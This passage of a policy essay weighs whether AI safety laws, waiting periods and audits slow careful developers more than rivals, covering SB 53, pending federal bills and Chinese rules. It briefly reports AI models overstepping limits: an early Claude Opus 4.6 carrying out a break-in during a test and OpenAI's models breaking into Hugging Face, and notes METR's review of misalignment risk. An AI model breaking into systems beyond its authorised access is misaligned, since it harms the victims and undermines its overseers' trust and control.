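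Outside reviews so far have been narrower. In March METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already spent weeks in public use without a major incident. But an early version of Opus 4.6 was responsible for the January break-in that Anthropic discovered in August. The break-in happened during a test without the usual safeguards, so it doesn't refute METR's judgment, but it shows that a lack of known incidents can be weak evidence of safety.

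In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms now that Anthropic has promised evaluators closer access. To establish P2, METR or a similar evaluator would also need that access at OpenAI, Google and any other rival, and the freedom to publish an unwelcome comparison.

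That is unlikely to happen soon inside a Chinese company. But many of the Chinese models that worry American companies are open-weight, so outsiders can download them and run the same tests without permission. They could at least compare the finished products, but they could not see how the company trained the model or what it does with unreleased ones.

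## Which developers a rule slows

Alder's chief executive assumed that the testing law would delay Alder and not Birch. Whether a rule burdens the careful developer more (P3) depends on which companies it binds and how many of its requirements each one already meets.

### How far a rule reaches

A voluntary commitment binds only a company that makes it and takes it seriously, so a careful developer is slowed more than its rivals. In a September 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups told Senate leaders that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The White House accord has this weakness even though every signatory made the same promise. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside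 safety auditors. One company could hire a strict auditor and another a lenient one, and both would meet the deadline.

A domestic law for all large developers removes this difference between Alder and an American Birch. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, gives this as the reason for legislation. He wants independent monitors inside every AI company. Such a law would still leave a Chinese Birch free to carry on.

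Some laws affect businesses based elsewhere by regulating what they sell. California restricts the sale of pork based on how farmers raise their sows, and pig farmers around the country changed their practices because the Californian market is so big, according to a Lawfare article. The article argues that the Supreme Court decision upholding the pork law does not carry over to AI. It objects to state rules on training because laboratories don't train a separate model for each state, so one state's rule could change the product for the whole country. For P3, though, that reach is reassuring, because a company could not escape such a rule by moving its office. The European Union's AI Act similarly applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based.

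A rule about sales can't stop a foreign laboratory from training a model or using it privately. It also has a downside for customers. According to *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies publicly opposed possible American restrictions on Chinese open models. Export controls on chips slow the foreign rival's training directly, whether or not it wants American customers, without slowing Alder's.

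An international agreement would burden the United States and China equally if both complied. The two countries have taken a much smaller step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which doesn't slow developers in either country. Amodei welcomed the hotline in a footnote.

| Kind of rule | Careful developer's burden compared with a domestic rival's | Compared with a foreign rival's |
|---|---|---|
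| Voluntary commitment | More | More |
| Domestic law on all large developers | The same or less | Usually more |
| Law that reaches foreigners through sales | The same or less | The same or less for models sold there, more for the rest |
| Chip export controls | The same | Less |
| International agreement | The same or less | The same or less, if both comply |

### Writing down what a careful company already does

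The table lists "the same or less" because a minimum standard delays a company only by the difference between the standard and its present practice. Suppose Alder already tests each model for three months and Birch for two weeks. A law requiring two months of tests doesn't delay Alder but delays Birch by six weeks, so Alder's three-month lead grows to four and a half months. A law requiring five months delays Alder by two months and Birch by four and a half, so Alder's lead grows to five and a half.

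This holds however strict the minimum is. P3 is false if the law reaches both companies, both obey it, and it requires more of what Alder already does. To defend P3, Alder's chief executive would have to show that one of those conditions fails. Birch might move abroad or cheat. Or the law might require something unrelated to Alder's precautions, like the face-recognition standard in the story about Alice, so that Alder's months of testing would not help it comply.

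California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, stays close to existing practice. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and publish information about each new frontier model when they release it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require them to wait for approval. Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025, saying it would formalize what it and other leading developers already did. Anthropic therefore had little to change, while a company with no framework had to write one.

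But a company with no framework may not have had to do much to comply. SB 53 lets each developer write its own, so Birch can write an undemanding one and follow it. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, the legal scholar Salib (2025) praises this flexibility in two similar bills, SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, which the state legislature passed in 2025. Both let AI companies choose among thousands of possible safeguards. This protects innovation, as he argues, but it also means that such laws close little of the safety gap. SB 53 is weak evidence for P3 and also a modest gain in safety.

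A bill could instead base its standard on the practices of the most careful company. Representative Sam Liccardo proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, identify the industry's best practices for each kind of risk. A model that met them would be protected from liability under state law for that risk, and CAISI would raise the standard as practices improved. Alder would get the protection with almost no changes, and Birch would have to improve or go without it. This is nearly the reverse of P3. But the industry's best practices may be poor, as the companies' grades for existential safety suggest, and the bill could then protect models with poor safeguards against the gravest risks.

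### The bills before Congress

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Law or bill | Status | Main requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | The state enforces, with no routine testing |
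| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill from Rep. Lori Trahan | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organizations |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Schiff on 3 December | Government approval before release | Independent organizations |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Federal safety standards, liability, possible limits on growth in capabilities | Government evaluators inside companies |

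The FRONTIER Act is the closest to SB 53. The original July version, since revised, required independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that varied by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Companies that already admit outside evaluators would have little more to do.

The MONITOR Act, whose introduction Targeted News Service reported, could delay a careful company because even a safe model would have to wait for approval. But Alder falls behind Birch only if the regulator takes longer to review Alder's models. This could happen if Alder is the first to submit a model with a new ability and the regulator has to work out how to judge it. Firms that go first in regulated industries often complain about such delays. A model that fails review and needs repairs would wait much longer, though,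 and Birch's models should fail more often.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office (2026) says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* that the bill combines civil penalties with emergency power to stop dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues add that evaluators would test models before companies used them even internally, which matters because a company can speed up its research with a model it never releases. Developers would also be liable for unintended harm their models did to third parties, so each company would pay in proportion to the harm its own models did. If Alder's models have a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage and Birch's have a 3% chance, the law costs Alder an expected $10 million a year and Birch $30 million.

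One provision could slow the careful developer more than its rival. CAISI could require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which would slow the fastest developers most. Suppose the limit is three points a month on some test, and Alder is improving by four and Birch by three. The limit slows Alder by a point a month and doesn't slow Birch, so P3 is true. But if Alder was nine points ahead when the limit began, it stays nine points ahead and only stops pulling away. Birch could overtake only by improving faster than Alder, and the limit prevents that as long as Alder keeps improving by three points a month.

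Under a fixed ceiling, by contrast, every company would have to stop at the same level until the government raised it for all of them at once, so Birch would catch up while Alder waited. Altman and Brockman's proposal avoids this by letting each company past a threshold once it shows that its safeguards are sufficient. If Alder could do that in two months and Birch needed five, Alder's lead would grow by three months.

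Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is time, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. That is about seven times the longest recent lead among the top American companies, so nobody can say which of them would be ahead when the measures took effect. An opponent who fears displacement would have to argue that the rule would hurt whichever careful company was leading by then.

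Anthropic's lobbying doesn't clearly fit the claim that strict rules cost careful companies less than careless ones, which implies that the company with the best grades should want strict rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged that a draft bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought it could even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model, and concluded that business interests had won. In his November essay, Amodei asked for considerably more. Perhaps Anthropic changed its mind, or perhaps it expects a strict law to cost it a good deal even if the law costs its competitors more. A company can dislike a law that improves its relative position, because its revenue depends on the models it sells rather than its lead over competitors.

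### A wait before the next model

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps develop the next one would control the pace of AI most directly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) treats Anthropic's own shorter wait of 14 days as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic wants the law to require a wait at least four times as long as the one it will accept on its own. The difference roughly indicates how much it thinks it would lose by slowing down alone.

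Waiting periods delay a company by less than the total time spent waiting, because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added waits to the AI Futures Project's model of rapid AI progress. They found that a 60-day wait for each generation of models delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a dangerous level. If research stopped completely during each of Anthropic's 14-day waits, the total delay would be 84 days, more than twice the 37 days that Gould and Bostock found.

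The table compares these delays with the leads that researchers measured in the autumn. It assumes that a company's lead in reaching superintelligence would be the same as its lead in released models, and that companies outside the rule would lose no time.

| Who waits | Rival | Lead before | Delay | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company, 14 days | Leading American competitor | 42 to 75 days | 37 days | 5 to 38 days |
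| One company, 60 days | Leading American competitor | 42 to 75 days | 126 days | 51 to 84 days behind |
| All American companies, 60 days | Leading American competitor | 42 to 75 days | 126 days each | 42 to 75 days |
| All American companies, 60 days | Best open-weight model | 93 days | 126 days | 33 days behind |
| All American companies, 60 days | Chinese developers, by Amodei's estimate | About 180 to 365 days | 126 days | 54 to 239 days |

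A company that adopted the 60-day wait alone would probably lose first place, while one that adopted the 14-day wait could narrowly keep it. A domestic law would preserve the order among American companies, but it might let a Chinese company overtake them, depending on which measure of the gap is right. Both assumptions behind the table make the law look worse than it would be, because Chinese developers have far less computing power for automated research and rely partly on copying American models, which the law would delay. The fourth row is still a reason for caution, because a 90-day wait would use up more of the lead, and the lead over the best open-weight model has been as short as 64 days.

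Even among American companies, a wait that applied to all of them would most slow the company whose research depends most on its newest model. The Straits Times reports a finding by METR that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Suppose a leader's new model would make its research twice as fast as unaided research, and its old model makes it 1.8 times as fast. Working with the old model for 60 days then loses 12 days of unaided research, which takes six days to make up with the new model. If a trailing competitor's new and old models make its research 1.3 and 1.2 times as fast, it needs just under five days to make up its loss. In this example, the wait delays the leader by little more than a day longer per model.

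If Alder waits alone but sells its new model in the meantime, Birch can use the model to speed up research that Alder has forbidden itself to do. A law covering every frontier company would prevent this if it restricted how companies used each other's models as well as their own.

A short wait slows developers only a little, but it also adds little time for safety work. Amodei has argued that slowing down could provide an extra year or two for that work, and Gould and Bostock say that his proposals would add far less. A rule that delays every developer by about four months gives safety researchers about four extra months. Anyone who thinks the model is roughly right can't call the wait crippling or claim that it provides a year or two for safety work.

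### Fixed costs and small companies

Sacks bases his charge of regulatory capture on "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs with a single family of models, VandeHei and Allen report. Sacks also said that Amodei's rules would not work at all for the "long tail" of small custom models that businesses are adopting.

Few people have published estimates of what frontier rules cost. In 2025, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, asked several AI models to read the RAISE bill and estimate the hours of work it would require. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in later years. At an assumed $200 an hour, the first year would cost between about $210,000 and $560,000. These figures rest on guesses by AI models, and they cover staff time but not product delays.

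Sacks is right that such a cost matters more to a small company. The high estimate is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and 11% for one that takes in $5 million. The European Commission's 2021 estimates for the AI Act also support him. The Commission estimated that meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The system itself would cost about €170,000, so compliance would add 5% to 9%. That could be a serious burden for someone selling many small systems, each with its own file.

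But costs like these would widen Alder's lead over the small companies behind it, which is the opposite of P3. In the earlier calculation, *d* would be zero or negative.

Even so, one part of a law could entrench the leader while another part held it back. The SAFE AI Act's reporting duties are a fixed cost, so they burden small companies most, while its limit on growth would delay the fastest companies most. Reporting is also much the smaller burden. The work in Rinehart's high estimate would occupy fewer than two people for a year, whereas Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work in one spring without any law requiring it. If a rule noticeably slows a careful company, the cause will be a delay or a change in how it trains models, and the paperwork will hardly matter.

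Legislators usually respond to the complaint about small companies by setting a threshold. SB 53 has a $500 million revenue threshold, and the original FRONTIER Act had tiers. RAISE and SB 1047 covered only companies spending more than $100 million on training, and Salib argues that the few startups with budgets that large can afford to write a safety plan and follow it. Lawfare notes that Amodei also repeatedly asks lawmakers to spare smaller companies that aren't at the frontier. Thresholds like these leave out most of Sacks's long tail of custom models.

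Every exemption, however, makes P3 a little more plausible, because a company below the threshold can move faster than one above it. Some companies below a revenue threshold are also large in the ways that matter for safety. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling a product, yet a revenue threshold would treat it as a small startup. A threshold based on computing power would cover such a company but could miss a follower that distilled a leader's model with a small fraction of the computing power. The higher the threshold, the more it favors reckless newcomers over established leaders. A law can reduce this conflict by basing heavy duties on what a model can do, regardless of who made it or how much it cost, and by keeping the paperwork short. That requires a regulator able to measure capabilities,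 which the federal bills would begin to create.

The charge of regulatory capture also comes from abroad. Global Times quotes Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who says that testing and audits would "slow competitors more than the leaders themselves". Another analyst calls the proposed slowdown a way for the front-runners to turn a short lead into lasting barriers. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big American laboratories are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial edge. Suspicion about motives doesn't settle how a rule would work, but these critics predict that Anthropic and OpenAI would gain ground, while American opponents of the same rules predict that China would take the lead. The Chinese critics are also partly objecting to the export controls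 in Amodei's plan, which would slow Chinese companies more than American ones.

### Rules that don't need China

A domestic law usually burdens Alder more than it burdens a Chinese rival. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, thinks this matters less than people assume. In *AI Regulation and the China Question* (2026), he argues against the claim that America should not regulate AI unless China does too. He writes that nobody says Americans should be unable to sue a polluting power plant until China allows such lawsuits, or that the Clean Air Act should have waited for a Chinese one. The pollution harms people at home, and domestic law protects them whatever China does.

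Sunstein applies the same reasoning to AI. American companies can already be sued for libel, trespass and fraud, and prosecuted for crimes, and it would be hard to argue for suspending those laws until China had similar ones. In his view, a regulatory commission that went somewhat further in protecting, for example, property and cybersecurity might be a bad idea, but mostly not because China had failed to act. He favors such a commission as long as it deals with serious domestic risks and doesn't stifle useful innovation or endanger American interests. It could go wrong, he says, by adopting a rule against AI cyberattacks that also held back AI for defending against them.

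Sunstein doesn't dispute that the American company would have to obey the commission and the Chinese one wouldn't (P3). But he argues that the rule would still be worth having, so he rejects the claim of net harm (P4) for rules of this kind. A ban on breaking into other people's computers removes a danger at home and barely reduces a company's lead.

In a comment under Sunstein's essay, Matt Reardon objected that people are arguing about rules strong enough to make them feel secure against existential risk, not about whether any sensible AI regulation exists. Those rules, he wrote, restrict the work that might let one side win everything. He is right about Amodei's waiting period and the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth, which exist to slow development. Much of the rest of the bills fits Sunstein's category better. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the victim was another American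 company, and rules on incident reporting, testing and liability for such break-ins would be useful even if China never adopted any.

Even a rule on pace has some domestic benefit. Sunstein similarly argues that a country that cuts greenhouse gas emissions alone gets cleaner air and slightly less warming. For AI, the benefit of acting alone depends on who is ahead. While American companies lead, the first catastrophe is most likely to come from one of their models, and an American rule can make that less likely. The AI Futures Project defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level arrives within a particular jurisdiction. It suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation, although its own scenario put international coordination first. The benefit shrinks as the American lead does. If the rule itself uses up that lead, P3 is true in the way Alder's chief executive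 fears.

### What China already requires

The claim that regulation would handicap America often assumes that Chinese companies face no rules. Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* points out that China has built an extensive framework to regulate AI's risks. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules on training data and content. Those whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. By the spring of 2025, the Chinese internet regulator had registered more than 300 services. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

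In this respect China has gone further than the United States, where no federal statute requires a company to submit a chatbot for assessment before releasing it. An American law requiring approval before release would subject American companies to a kind of requirement that Chinese companies have faced for three years.

But the Chinese rules focus more on the content a service shows the public, including anything that might threaten the state, than on whether a model could build a weapon or escape control. They also exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a very capable model and use it to build the next one without passing the assessment. In September 2025 Chinese authorities published a framework that lists loss of control among the risks of AI, but it is guidance and not law.

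So China's rules are mostly of Sunstein's domestic kind. They narrow the difference in burden between American and Chinese developers under an American law about releases, but not under Amodei's waiting period. P3 therefore remains true of a Chinese rival when a rule is about pace, and opponents have their strongest case against such a rule. They still have to say how many days the rule would delay American companies and how many days ahead those companies are.
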